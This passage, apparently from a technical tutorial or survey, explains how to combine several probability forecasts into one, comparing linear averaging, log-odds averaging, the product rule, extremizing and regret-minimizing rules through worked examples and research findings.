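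More inspectors would make the failure clearer. With a thousand separate tests, the share of flags would settle close to 1/2 for a faulty part and 1/7 for a sound one, so the combined results would almost always show which kind a part was. The linear average of the inspectors' probabilities would be close to 0.4 for faulty parts and 0.257 for sound ones. Anyone who knows the tests could still use that average to tell the two apart, but a manager who takes it at face value and scraps parts above 0.5 would scrap almost none.

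The expected losses for three inspectors are these:

| Rule | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report the prior | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Product without the division | 0.186 | 0.604 |
| One inspector | 0.180 | 0.544 |
| Log-odds average | 0.164 | 0.505 |
| Linear average | 0.163 | 0.502 |
| Product rule (the benchmark) | 0.139 | 0.436 |

The reporting loss is zero here, so the whole 0.024 gap between the linear average and the benchmark is combination loss. Averaging achieves about two fifths of the improvement that the second and third tests make possible.

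Linear averaging has a guarantee that multiplying lacks. Whatever the outcome, the squared loss of a linear average equals the average of the members' squared losses minus their squared disagreement. For the inspectors, this is 0.180 − 0.017 = 0.163. The identity holds even if the members are badly calibrated or share all their evidence, so the average's squared loss is never higher than the expected squared loss of picking a member at random by the same weights. The product rule did far worse than that when the three inspectors had unknowingly read the same test.

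### What the best weights can recover

A natural remedy is to give some members more weight. DeGroot and Mortera (1991), in *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, considered a group of Bayesians who share a prior but have seen different data. They derived the best pool of any kind for conditionally independent data and, for other data, the linear weights that minimize expected squared loss. With two calibrated members and weights that sum to one, minimizing the loss gives the first member a weight of

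w₁ = (v₁ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two members' reports, and c is their covariance, which reflects how much the reports move together. A calibrated member's variance measures how informative that member is. If the second member knows everything the first knows, c equals v₁ and the first member gets no weight. *Calibration, sharpness and the weighting of experts in a linear opinion pool* also examines when a group should drop one of two dependent experts.

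Suppose the first two inspectors read the same test and the third ran a separate one. Equal weights count the shared test twice as heavily as the other. The best weights, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, lower the expected squared loss from 0.1686 to 0.1671. This closes about an eighth of the gap to the pooled-evidence probability, which now rests on two tests and has an expected loss of 0.1575. When all three tests are separate, the inspectors are interchangeable, so equal weights are already the best. After three flags, the average is 0.6 whatever the weights are, because a weighted average cannot leave the range of the reports.

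*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the generalized linear pool, which can produce probabilities outside that range. It applies the weights to each member's shift from the prior, and the weights need not sum to one. For the three separate tests, the best weight on each shift is 7/9, so the weights sum to 7/3, the slope found above. The expected squared loss falls to 0.140, almost the benchmark. The group's probabilities for zero to three flags become 0.067, 0.378, 0.689 and 1. The last is a serious problem because one in twenty parts with three flags is sound, so assigning probability 1 to a fault makes the expected log loss infinite. With other numbers, the formula can produce values above 1. Adding shifts in log odds avoids this, and a weight of one on each such shift gives the product rule.

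### Evidence that everyone sees

When a whole group receives new evidence, some averages give different results depending on whether the group updates before or after averaging. Suppose two inspectors report 0.6 and 0.2, and both then watch another independent test flag the part. If each updates first, their reports rise to 0.84 and 0.467, and the linear average is 0.653. If the group averages first, it starts from 0.4 and updates to 0.70. The log-odds average is 0.682 in either order. Rules for which the order makes no difference are called externally Bayesian, a term that dates to Madansky in 1964.

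Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the group averages before or after updating on the news, because its weights sum to one. The flag adds 1.25 to each inspector's log odds, so it also adds 1.25 to their weighted average. Madansky proved that a linear average can guarantee the same answer in both orders only if one member gets all the weight. Whoever decides when to release a piece of news can therefore influence a group that averages linearly.

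Elkin and Pettigrew defend linear pooling on this point. In their example, Daniel thought it very likely that a horse had won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. Once both learn that the horse won, they argue, Daniel deserves more weight because his prediction was better. A 1968 theorem of Raiffa's gives the exact adjustment, which multiplies each member's weight by the probability they had given the new evidence. The inspector at 0.6 expected a flag with probability 0.357 and the one at 0.2 with probability 0.214, so their weights become 5/8 and 3/8. The weighted average of their updated probabilities, 0.84 and 0.467, is then 0.70, the same result as pooling before updating.

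Consistency about the order does not make either answer correct. The two inspectors and the public test have produced two flags and a clean result, which together give a probability of 0.754. Geometric pooling handles the public flag properly but still dilutes what each inspector found in private. Dietrich showed in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019) that this conflict is general for evidence such as a test result, which shifts the probabilities of the events the group is judging but is not itself one of them. To respond correctly to such evidence, a group needs geometric weights that sum to one if everyone sees it and weights that each equal one if only one member does, and no function of the members' current probabilities can be correct in both cases.

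The product rule avoids this result because it also uses the prior. If the group applies the public flag to the shared prior as well as to both reports, the prior odds rise from 3/7 to 3/2. Dividing the product of the new reported odds, 4.59, by 3/2 gives odds of 3.06, which is again a probability of 0.754.

### When averaging is right

Bayes' rule prescribes Raiffa's adjustment for someone who thinks that exactly one member's account is right and is unsure which. Under that assumption, averaging is exact. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question in which "Cambridge" might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. A claim has a probability of 0.30 on one reading and 0.80 on the other. If the readings are equally likely, the claim's probability is 0.55; otherwise, the weights should be the probabilities of the readings. This does not conflict with Ranjan and Gneiting's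 theorem, because each number is calibrated only for the cases in which its reading applies.

The assumption also makes sense of the unwanted correlation described earlier. If either the member who says 0.2 or the one who says 0.8 has the right account of both events, then the first event's happening is evidence for the 0.8 member's account, and so makes the other event more likely. The assumption does not apply to the inspectors, because one inspector's clean result does not make a colleague's flag a mistake, and the group has to take account of both.

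Averaging also helps when people read the same evidence with error. Suppose three inspectors examine one X-ray, and each one's log odds equal the right value plus an independent error that is zero on average. The average of their log odds has a third of the error variance of a single reading. Adding their shifts from the prior would count the X-ray three times.

Tammet and colleagues give two cases in which geometric pooling is exactly right. One is the pair of overconfident models described earlier, since averaging their doubled log odds halves each one and adds the results. The other uses two trial runs of an AI model, with 12 failures in 20 tasks and 18 failures in 20, to show how geometric pooling measures evidence. Updating a uniform prior on each run gives two probability distributions over the model's failure rate. Their geometric pool is what an observer would believe after seeing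 15 failures in 20 tasks. If the runs used separate sets of tasks, the observer should believe what 30 failures in 40 would support, which has a similar centre but is more precise. If the runs may have used some of the same tasks, the more cautious geometric pool avoids double counting.

An average can also serve as a compromise between priors. The three inspectors who began at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 could reasonably settle on 0.30, which gives each an equal say. If they then see two flags and a clean result, their compromise rises to 0.754, but if they update separately and average afterwards, they get 0.69. A geometric compromise gives 0.72 in either order, which is a good reason to prefer it if they expect more shared evidence.

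### The price of the wrong rule

Tammet and colleagues measured how much worse each rule performs outside the conditions that suit it. They simulated 100,000 questions in each of several settings, with two reports per question, and compared every rule's log loss with that of the correct probability. The table gives the excess loss in bits (base-2 logarithms). Multiplication here is the product rule with a prior of 1/2.

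| Setting | Linear average | Log-odds average | Multiplication | Always say 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two readings applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Independent evidence, log odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

With independent evidence, linear averaging loses about a fifth of the available improvement over always saying 1/2. Multiplying in the first setting is worse than always saying 1/2. In these simulations, mistakenly averaging is therefore safer than mistakenly multiplying, though the losses accumulate. Tammet and colleagues illustrate them with bets at even odds, in which each bettor divides a fortune between the two outcomes in proportion to the bettor's probabilities. After 100 questions with independent evidence, someone who bets on linear averages has about 1/478 as much money as someone who bets on the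 correct probabilities.

Averaging and multiplying both treat the numbers as opinions about one event, so neither rule is right when the numbers are probabilities of two different events. If two programs have chances of 0.30 and 0.80 of passing a test and fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 0.86, but averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying gives 0.63. The excess loss in this setting was 0.214 bits for both averages and 0.269 for multiplication, which was hardly better than the 0.277 for always saying 1/2.

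Counting correct yes/no answers can miss all of these differences. For two reports, both averages and the multiplication formula exceed 1/2 exactly when the reports sum to more than 1, so the differences show up only at other thresholds. Tammet and colleagues considered a reviewer who can check an answer for a fifth of what it costs to release a faulty one, and who should therefore check whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.2. With independent evidence, averaging led to some wrong choices at that threshold, and in one comparison raised the avoidable cost per question from 0.165 to 0.182 of the cost of a faulty release. In the factory, the methods can lead to different decisions even at a threshold of 1/2. A part with two flags has a linear average of 0.467 and a pooled-evidence probability of 0.754, so a manager who scraps parts above 1/2 and relies on the average would pass 15 per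 cent of all parts even though their pooled-evidence probability is above 1/2.

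## Adjusting an average when evidence partly overlaps

Averaging suits people who hold the same evidence, and the product rule suits people whose evidence is separate. Most real groups share only some of their evidence. For example, two economists may read the same official statistics but talk to different firms. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) points out that experts often use similar models or have similar training, and that statistical models trained on the same data often pick up the same features. When evidence partly overlaps, averaging dilutes what each member knows privately, while multiplying counts the shared evidence more than once.

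The usual remedy is to compute an average and then move it further from a reference point, which is called extremizing. With the prior as the reference point, the formula in log odds is

pooled log odds = prior log odds + k × (average reported log odds − prior log odds)

The factor k determines how far to move the log-odds average. Setting k to 1 leaves the average unchanged, and setting it to the number of members gives the product rule. A factor below 1 moves the average towards the prior, which is called anti-extremizing.

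Suppose two inspectors share the result of one test, and each runs one more test alone. All three tests flag the part. Each inspector knows of two flags, which raise the odds from 3/7 to 5.25, so both report 0.84, and their average is also 0.84. The product rule gives 0.985 because it counts the shared flag twice. The correct probability given three flags is 0.948. Each flag adds 1.25 to the log odds, so each report is two flags above the prior and the correct answer is three flags above it. The average's distance from the prior in log odds should therefore be multiplied by 3/2. If ten inspectors shared one flag and each had another of their own, the factor would be 11/2, compared with 10 for entirely separate evidence.

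### When the reports hide what is shared

A factor of 1.5 is right for the two inspectors only when all three tests agree. Suppose each inspector has one flag and one clean result, so both report 0.467. If the shared test flagged the part, both private tests were clean, and the group's probability should be 0.338. If the shared test was clean, both private tests flagged the part, and the probability should be 0.754. The right factor is about 0.24 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, even though the inspectors' reports are identical.

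When both inspectors report 0.467, someone who knows how they divided the tests, but not the results, can do no better than 0.467 either. The flag is on the shared test in 69 per cent of such cases, and the probability is then 0.338. In the other 31 per cent it is 0.754, and the weighted average is 0.467. The table shows every possible pair of reports.

| Reports | Share of all parts | Log-odds average | Product rule | Share of these parts that are faulty |
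|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 and 0.84 | 4.0% | 0.840 | 0.985 | 94.8% |
| 0.84 and 0.467 | 9.9% | 0.682 | 0.915 | 75.4% |
| 0.467 and 0.467 | 16.1% | 0.467 | 0.641 | 46.7% |
| 0.467 and 0.127 | 22.2% | 0.263 | 0.229 | 33.8% |
| 0.127 and 0.127 | 47.8% | 0.127 | 0.047 | 7.8% |

In the fourth row, the average is on the wrong side of the prior. Both inspectors' reports include a shared clean result, and one inspector also has a flag. One flag and two clean results should put the group's probability slightly above 0.30, but the average is below it, and extremizing makes the error worse.

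A group that has to use one factor for every case must compromise, and in this example the factor with the lowest expected log loss is about 1.29.

| Rule | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule (factor 2) | 0.155 | 0.482 |
| Log-odds average (factor 1) | 0.148 | 0.460 |
| Factor 1.5 | 0.148 | 0.457 |
| Factor 1.29 | 0.147 | 0.454 |
| Best use of the two reports | 0.145 | 0.448 |
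| All three test results | 0.139 | 0.436 |

Treating the evidence as separate does much more harm than leaving the average unadjusted. The difference between the last two rows is reporting loss, which comes entirely from the cases in which both inspectors report 0.467. The inspectors could remove this loss by saying what the shared test showed.

Tammet and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a prior of 1/2. When two calibrated reports were each based on one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, and every factor scored at least 0.044 bits per question worse than the correct probability.

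### A model of partial overlap

Satopää and colleagues developed the partial information framework, a theory of how much to extremize. It assumes that forecasters are calibrated and share a prior, so they disagree only because they use different information. The researchers contrast this with the measurement-error view, in which everyone estimates the same ideal probability with random error. That view justifies averaging, but they doubt that forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and differ only because of small mistakes.

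Their main model treats everything that bears on an event as a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the total is positive. The total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the prior is 1/2. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool and knows only the sum X of the pieces in it. The rest of the pool adds a normally distributed amount with variance 1 − δ, so the forecaster reports

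p = Φ(X / √(1 − δ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the simplest version, all n forecasters see equally large fractions, and any two of them share a proportion λ of what each one sees.

The best estimate of the total then depends only on the sum of the forecasters' X values. That sum has variance nδ(1 + (n − 1)λ), and its covariance with the total is nδ. Dividing the covariance by the variance shows that the best estimate is the sum divided by 1 + (n − 1)λ. This estimate accounts for a share mδ of the total's variance, where

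m = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

We can think of m as the effective number of forecasters, because m people with entirely separate evidence would know as much. The uncertainty that remains has variance 1 − mδ. To get the factor, we compare the group's probability with the average of the members' reports on the scale Φ⁻¹(p), known as the probit scale, which behaves much like log odds:

k = m × √((1 − δ) / (1 − mδ))

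The square root is there because a group that knows more has less uncertainty left. If each forecaster sees 5 per cent of the pool, the factors are as follows:

| Overlap λ | Two forecasters | Ten forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a large group, even a small overlap greatly reduces the factor. With ten forecasters, an overlap of a quarter reduces it from 13.8 to 3.3. However large the group, m cannot exceed 1/λ, so a group whose members share half their information is never more informative than two people who share none.

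These factors make the best use of the reports alone. The factor that would reproduce the probability based on all the evidence, however, varies from case to case, as it did for the inspectors. Satopää and colleagues prove that it can take any value, even a negative one. But unless all the forecasters use the same information, it is above 1 more than half the time, so extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt. This is why extremizing can work well over many questions and still fail on some of them.

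The model can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question, without any past results, because better-informed people tend to report probabilities further from 1/2 and people with overlapping information tend to report similar ones. A draft of Satopää and colleagues' paper that includes the appendices shows how to find the values of δ and λ that make the observed forecasts most likely. The method relies on the forecasters being calibrated. Overconfident forecasters also report probabilities far from 1/2, so the estimates would overstate how well informed they are.

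### What forecasting tournaments found

Much of the evidence on extremizing comes from a forecasting tournament that the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity began in 2011, with 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) analysed forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula multiplies the average log odds by one fitted factor, so the reference point, which the adjustment leaves unchanged, is 1/2. It was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

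Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, also found that averages matched reality better when moved towards 0 or 1. One reason is that forecasters have different information. The other is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end pull the average towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 0.95, and two forecasters err by 1.5 in log odds in opposite directions. They report 0.988 and 0.809, which average 0.90. Averaging their log odds gives 0.95. A linear average may therefore need some extremizing even when everyone has the same evidence, and averaging log odds may provide part of the improvement that extremizing gives.

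Satopää and colleagues tested their partial information model on the tournament's second year. They used 44 "superforecasters", whom the project had selected as the top 1 per cent in the first year, and 123 events, of which 23 happened. Each event had between 17 and 34 forecasts. The squared losses were:

| Method | Squared loss |
|---|---|
| Always report the share of events that happened | 0.152 |
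| Linear average | 0.132 |
| Log-odds average | 0.128 |
| Probit average | 0.128 |
| Partial information model | 0.123 |

The model improved on the base rate by 0.029, compared with 0.020 for the linear average. It was better calibrated than the averages and distinguished more sharply between events that happened and those that didn't. It did this without using past outcomes to choose a factor. But 123 events are a small sample for judging a difference of 0.005, and Satopää and colleagues present the test as a demonstration, not a thorough evaluation. The model's prior of 1/2 was also a poor match for these questions, since only 19 per cent of the events happened.

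How much extremizing an average needed depended on the forecasters. The average of a team of superforecasters, who shared information, often needed little or none. Averages from people who rated their own expertise highly also needed less. Satopää and colleagues explain both findings by overlap, since people who each know most of what there is to know must share much of their evidence.

Later work suggests that the measurement-error view is also partly right. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied many methods to forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and separated the effects of bias, random noise and valid information. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and extracted more of the forecasters' information. Real forecasts differ because of both mistakes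 and private evidence, and only the private evidence is a reason to extremize a log-odds average.

### When an average should move inward

Lichtendahl and colleagues asked when the best group probability is closer to the prior than the average is. In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the probability that the next borrower will default. Before seeing any records, they consider all default rates equally likely, so the prior is 1/2. Each then sees the records of two past borrowers. One analyst sees two defaults and reports 3/4. The other sees one default and one repayment and reports 1/2. Their average is 0.625.

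If the analysts saw four different borrowers, the group knows of three defaults in four loans. The right probability is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.667, so the average should move away from the prior. If the analysts had one borrower in common, that borrower must have defaulted, because the analyst who reports 3/4 saw only defaults. The group then knows of two defaults in three loans, and the right probability is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.60, which is closer to the prior than the average is. The average gives the shared default too much weight because it appears in both reports, while the repayment appears in only one.

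A linear average can be too extreme even when all the evidence is separate. With a prior of 0.3, reports of 0.95 and 0.01 average 0.48, but the product rule gives 0.31. Averaging probabilities gives too little weight to the second member's very strong evidence against the claim.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also fitted a flexible pooling formula to the predictions of three machine-learning models. They used data on about 1.06 million American mortgages, of which 8.5 per cent defaulted, and 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3 per cent were bad purchases. The formula moved the simple average outward in about 80 per cent of cases and inward in the rest. Its log loss on data not used for fitting was 0.2327 for mortgages, compared with 0.2347 for the simple average, and 0.2925 for cars, compared with 0.2966.

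The result is only weak evidence for their formula. The rescaled log-odds average, which uses 1/2 as its reference point, did almost as well, with losses of 0.2329 and 0.2928. Lichtendahl and colleagues also chose one setting of their own formula by its score on the held-out data, which gave it a slight advantage. The reference point probably made little difference because the three models shared so much information. The fitted weights on their predictions sum to only 1.06 for mortgages and 1.08 for cars, so the adjustment moves the average very little from whichever reference point is used.

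### Choosing the reference point

When the factor is well above 1, the reference point matters much more. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about one day in ten. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that a 40 per cent forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30 per cent forecast, although it is closer to 1/2. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30 per cent. Both have found evidence for rain. A factor of 2 measured from the prior of 0.1 raises the group's forecast to 62 per cent, but the same factor measured from 1/2 lowers it to 16 per cent. Measuring from 1/2 repeats the earlier mistake of multiplying reports without dividing by the prior.

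In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) also concluded that a weighted average should move away from the overall mean of the quantity being forecast, for quantities as well as probabilities. For yes/no questions, that mean is the prior, which a group can often estimate from the share of similar past questions that turned out "yes". Using 1/2 makes sense only if "yes" and "no" were about equally likely before anyone saw private evidence. Many tournament questions ask whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, so their priors are often well below 1/2.

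### Fitting the factor

Members can rarely say exactly how much of their evidence overlaps, so groups usually estimate the factor from past questions. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, the typical method is to choose the value that would have most improved past forecasts. The reports alone may not be enough to estimate the factor. Satopää and colleagues construct cases in which two forecasters make independent observations and the correct combined probability changes while the pattern of their reports stays the same. Two reports of 0.7 should combine into 0.7 in one version and 0.9 in another, and a group can distinguish the versions only by using the outcomes.

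If all the questions have about the same prior, the group can fit

pooled log odds = c + k × average reported log odds

by logistic regression, which chooses c and k to minimize log loss on the past questions. The constant c takes care of the reference point, since it equals (1 − k) times the prior log odds if the earlier formula holds. If the priors differ, the group should subtract each question's prior log odds from the average before fitting k, and add them back afterwards. Reports of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds, so the group also needs a limit. Satopää and colleagues replaced them with 0.001 and 0.999.

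The fitted factor corrects for miscalibration as well as overlap. In the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, two forecasters with separate evidence who reported only half the correct log odds needed a factor of 4. The overconfident models described earlier, which doubled their log odds, needed a factor of 1. A factor near 1 therefore does not prove that everyone has read the same sources. For the same reason, a factor fitted to one group may not suit another, or even the same group after its members have learned to correct their underconfidence.

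### Checking the adjustment

The fitted factor will always look at least as good as no adjustment on the questions used to fit it, because a factor of 1, which leaves the average unchanged, was among the options. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this freedom to choose the factor as a reason for scepticism about extremizing. Small samples make the problem worse. For the two inspectors, the best factor is 1.29, but a factor fitted to 100 past parts has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily come out as 1.0 or 1.5. With 1,000 parts, the standard error falls to about 0.08.

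The group should therefore judge the factor on questions that weren't used to choose it. Lichtendahl and colleagues split their data into ten parts, fitted their formula on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. For forecasts made over several years, fitting on earlier questions and testing on later ones is more realistic. Questions about the same election or war should stay on the same side of the split, because their outcomes are related. If the factor doesn't perform better than a factor of 1 on the held-out questions, the group has no good reason to use it.

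A calibration plot helps show whether the adjustment is too small or too large. The group sorts its pooled forecasts into bins and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the average forecast. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the adjustment is too small, events happen more often than forecast when the forecast is well above the prior, and less often when it is well below, so the curve is steeper than the diagonal. When the inspectors average their log-odds, for example, 94.8 per cent of the parts given a probability of 0.84 are faulty, as are 7.8 per cent of those given 0.127. If the adjustment is too large, the curve is flatter than the diagonal. When the inspectors use the product rule, only 75 per cent of the parts given 0.915 are faulty, while 7.8 per cent of those given 0.047 are.

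If the curve lies entirely above or below the diagonal, the forecasts are all too low or all too high, respectively, and the group should change the constant before the factor. Each bin also needs enough questions, since one outcome in a bin of ten moves the plotted share by ten percentage points.

A calibration plot cannot show reporting loss, even when calibration is perfect. When both inspectors report 0.467, their average is exactly calibrated, but they could improve on it by saying what the shared test showed.

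## Choosing a rule when the overlap is unknown

Fitting an extremizing factor requires a record of past questions and their outcomes. A patient who hears two prognoses has no such record, and neither does a new minister consulting advisers for the first time. Arieli and colleagues studied this one-off problem, in which the person combining the reports doesn't know the prior, what evidence the members might have seen, or how much of it they share. That person can't tell whether to average or multiply, but can still look for a rule that never does very badly.

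### Regret

Arieli and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The combiner picks a rule that turns the reports into one probability. An adversary then picks the prior and the probabilities with which each piece of evidence arises, which together make up an information structure. The rule's regret is the largest extra loss that the adversary can cause, compared with the omniscient expert:

regret of f = largest value of E[(f − P(Y|s))²] over all the information structures allowed

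Here f is again the rule's output, and P(Y|s) is the probability given the pooled evidence. A regret of 0.01 means the root-mean-square distance between the two is never more than 0.1.

Always answering 1/2 has a squared loss of exactly 1/4 whatever the outcome, so its regret cannot exceed 1/4. If the adversary may pick any information structure, no rule can guarantee less regret. The proof uses two members who each learn nothing about the question from their own evidence, and so always report 1/2, even though their combined evidence settles it.

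The loss in this example is all reporting loss, which no rule can prevent. Arieli and colleagues therefore altered the example so that the reports reveal the answer to anyone who knows the information structure. Each report is now slightly above or slightly below 1/2, and the truth depends on whether the two reports match. But a match means "yes" under one structure and "no" under another. A combiner who doesn't know which structure applies still can't do noticeably better than 1/2, and the whole loss is now combination loss.

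A useful guarantee therefore requires some assumption about the evidence. Most of the results are for two members, and assume either that one knows everything the other knows or that their evidence is conditionally independent.

### One member knows everything the other knows

Suppose a specialist reads a family doctor's notes and then runs one more test. The specialist now has all the doctor's evidence plus the new result, so the pooled-evidence probability is the one the specialist reports. But someone combining the two probabilities may not be able to tell which came from the better-informed person.

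Averaging gives the less informed member half the weight. It does worst when the prior is 1/2, one member has seen nothing and reports 1/2, and the other has learned the truth and reports 0 or 1. The average is then 1/4 or 3/4, which is 1/4 away from the right answer, so the regret is 1/16, or 0.0625.

Following whichever report is further from 1/2 is even riskier. Suppose the less informed member reports 0.2 or 0.8 equally often. After a report of 0.2, the extra evidence moves the other member to 0 with probability 5/7 and to 0.7 with probability 2/7. After a report of 0.8, it moves them to 1 with probability 5/7 and to 0.3 with probability 2/7. So in two cases out of seven, the reports are 0.2 and 0.7, or 0.8 and 0.3. The rule then follows the less informed member and differs from the better informed member's report by 0.5, so its regret is at least 0.071.

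The best rule lies between these two. It averages the reports, weighting each report x by its precision, 1/(x(1 − x)), which grows as x approaches 0 or 1. If the reports are more than 0.4 apart, it weights them by the square roots of their precisions instead, which makes the weights more equal. If one report is exactly 0 or 1, the result is that report. Reports of 0.6 and 0.9 have precisions of 4.2 and 11.1, so they combine into 0.82, whereas plain averaging gives 0.75. Reports of 0.2 and 0.7 are far enough apart for the rule to use square roots, and they combine into 0.43.

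Arieli and colleagues found that this precision-weighted rule has a regret of (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, and proved that no rule has less. To see why, let the less informed member report x or 1 − x equally often, with x below 1/2. After x, the better-informed member moves either to 0 or to 1 − x, and after 1 − x, either to 1 or to x. The two reports are then x and 1 − x in a share x/(1 − x) of all cases. Either member could be the better-informed one, so the combiner can do no better than 1/2, which misses by 1/2 − x. The expected extra loss is

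x/(1 − x) × (1/2 − x)²

This is largest at x = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.19, where it equals 0.0225. Nearly a quarter of the time, the combiner then receives reports of 0.19 and 0.81 and cannot tell which to believe.

### Independent evidence without the prior

If the members' evidence is conditionally independent, the product rule gives the exact answer to anyone who knows the prior. Arieli and colleagues suggest that a combiner who doesn't know it should guess it from the reports. Their average-prior rule applies the product rule as if the prior were the average of the two reports:

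pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ / (odds of the average report)

Reports of 0.6 and 0.9 have odds of 1.5 and 9. Their average is 0.75, with odds of 3, so the pooled odds are 4.5 and the probability is 0.82. This matches the precision-weighted result, and not by coincidence. A little algebra shows that the average-prior rule and weighting by precision are the same formula:

x₁x₂(2 − x₁ − x₂) / (x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂))

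The average-prior rule is therefore equivalent to a weighted average of the reports and, unlike the product rule with the true prior, can never give an answer outside their range. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where that matters. The prior chance of rain is 30 per cent, and two forecasters with independent evidence each report either 10 or 50 per cent. If both report 50, the right answer is 70. The average-prior rule returns 50, because averaging the two reports puts the prior at 50, which would mean that neither forecaster had learned anything.

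The rule's regret is 0.0260. In the worst case, the prior is 0.12. One member has no evidence and so reports 0.12, while the other reports 0.746 in 16 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. The right answer is always the second member's report, but the rule combines 0.12 and 0.746 into 0.34. Arieli and colleagues lowered the regret to 0.0250 by guessing that the prior was 0.49 times the sum of the reports, plus 0.02 if the sum exceeded 1.

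No rule can get below 0.0225 here either. Suppose the prior is 0.19 and each member's evidence either rules the claim out or raises its probability to 1/2. If both report 1/2, both have found evidence for the claim, and the right answer is 0.81. Now suppose the prior is 0.81 and each member's evidence either proves the claim or lowers its probability to 1/2. If both report 1/2 in this case, the right answer is 0.19. A combiner who sees only the reports can't distinguish these cases and has to answer 1/2.

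Guo and colleagues nearly closed the gap between 0.0250 and 0.0225 by simulating the game on a computer. The adversary starts with equal weights on a large grid of information structures. In each round, the program finds the best rule against the current weights, and the adversary then shifts weight towards the structures on which that rule did worst. Averaging the rules from all the rounds gives a rule close to the best possible one, with a regret of 0.0226. It differs from the earlier rules mainly when both reports are near 0.1 or both are near 0.9, where it gives a more extreme probability. But it is a table of numbers with interpolation between them rather than a formula.

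Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, then found a formula that does as well:

pooled log odds = α × (log odds of report 1 + log odds of report 2)

With α = 0.5168, the regret is 0.0226, within 0.0001 of the limit. Setting α to 0.5 gives the plain log-odds average, so this rule extremizes that average away from 1/2 by a factor of only 1.03. The two rules' probabilities never differ by more than 0.0075, so the regret of the plain log-odds average is below 0.025. With two reports and no other information, averaging log odds is therefore close to the best one can do, and its regret is less than half that of averaging probabilities.

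Any regret guarantee for conditionally independent evidence also holds when one member knows everything the other knows, so the combiner doesn't need to decide which case applies. Suppose the second member knows everything the first knows, and the first reports 0.4. The situation is then the same as if the prior were 0.4 and the first member had no evidence, which is a case of conditional independence.

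A record of past reports solves the problem in both cases, even without the outcomes. As Chen and colleagues point out, a calibrated member's reports average to the prior, which is all the combiner needs to apply the product rule. If one member knows more, that member's reports vary more, so the combiner can identify and follow him or her. If the evidence is unrestricted, however, the regret remains 1/4 even when the combiner knows how often each member makes each report.

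### When the possible risks are unknown

All these results for independent evidence assume that the evidence is independent given whether the event happens. Chen and colleagues argue that evidence often concerns an underlying condition rather than the event itself. For example, an emergency doctor may have an AI system's risk score and a specialist's opinion about a patient. Both rest on signs of whether the patient's condition is low-risk or high-risk, and even a high-risk patient may recover. The earlier example of two people who watched different flips of one coin had the same structure.

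Suppose half of all patients are low-risk, with a 0.10 chance of a bad outcome, and half are high-risk, with a 0.50 chance. The prior probability of a bad outcome is then 0.30. A member who reports 0.40 believes there is a 0.75 chance that the patient is high-risk. If two members report 0.40 based on independent signs, the chance that the patient is high-risk rises to 0.90, and the chance of a bad outcome is 0.46. The product rule with the correct prior gives 0.51, which is higher than any patient's risk.

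If the two possible risks are θ₁ and θ₂, the right method adds ln((x − θ₁)/(θ₂ − x)) for each report x, instead of the ordinary log odds, and subtracts the same expression for the prior. But the risks vary between hospitals and over time, so the combiner may not know either one. The table compares regret when the combiner knows the risks are 0 and 1, as in the earlier results, with regret when the risks could be any two numbers.

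| Rule for two independent reports | Chances known to be 0 and 1 | Chances unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average-prior rule | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| Average-prior rule with adjusted guess | 0.0250 | 0.0303 |
| Log-odds rule of Chen and colleagues | 0.0226 (α = 0.517) | 0.0255 (α = 0.585) |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

Not knowing the chances makes the problem strictly harder, since the limit of 0.0234 in the last row is higher than the regret of 0.0226 that a rule can achieve when they are known. Chen and colleagues prove this limit using members who always report 1/6 or 5/6. If the possible chances are 0 and 5/6, a report of 5/6 proves that the higher chance applies, so when the members disagree the right answer is 5/6. If the possible chances are 1/6 and 1, a report of 1/6 proves that the lower chance applies, so the right answer to the same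 disagreement is 1/6.

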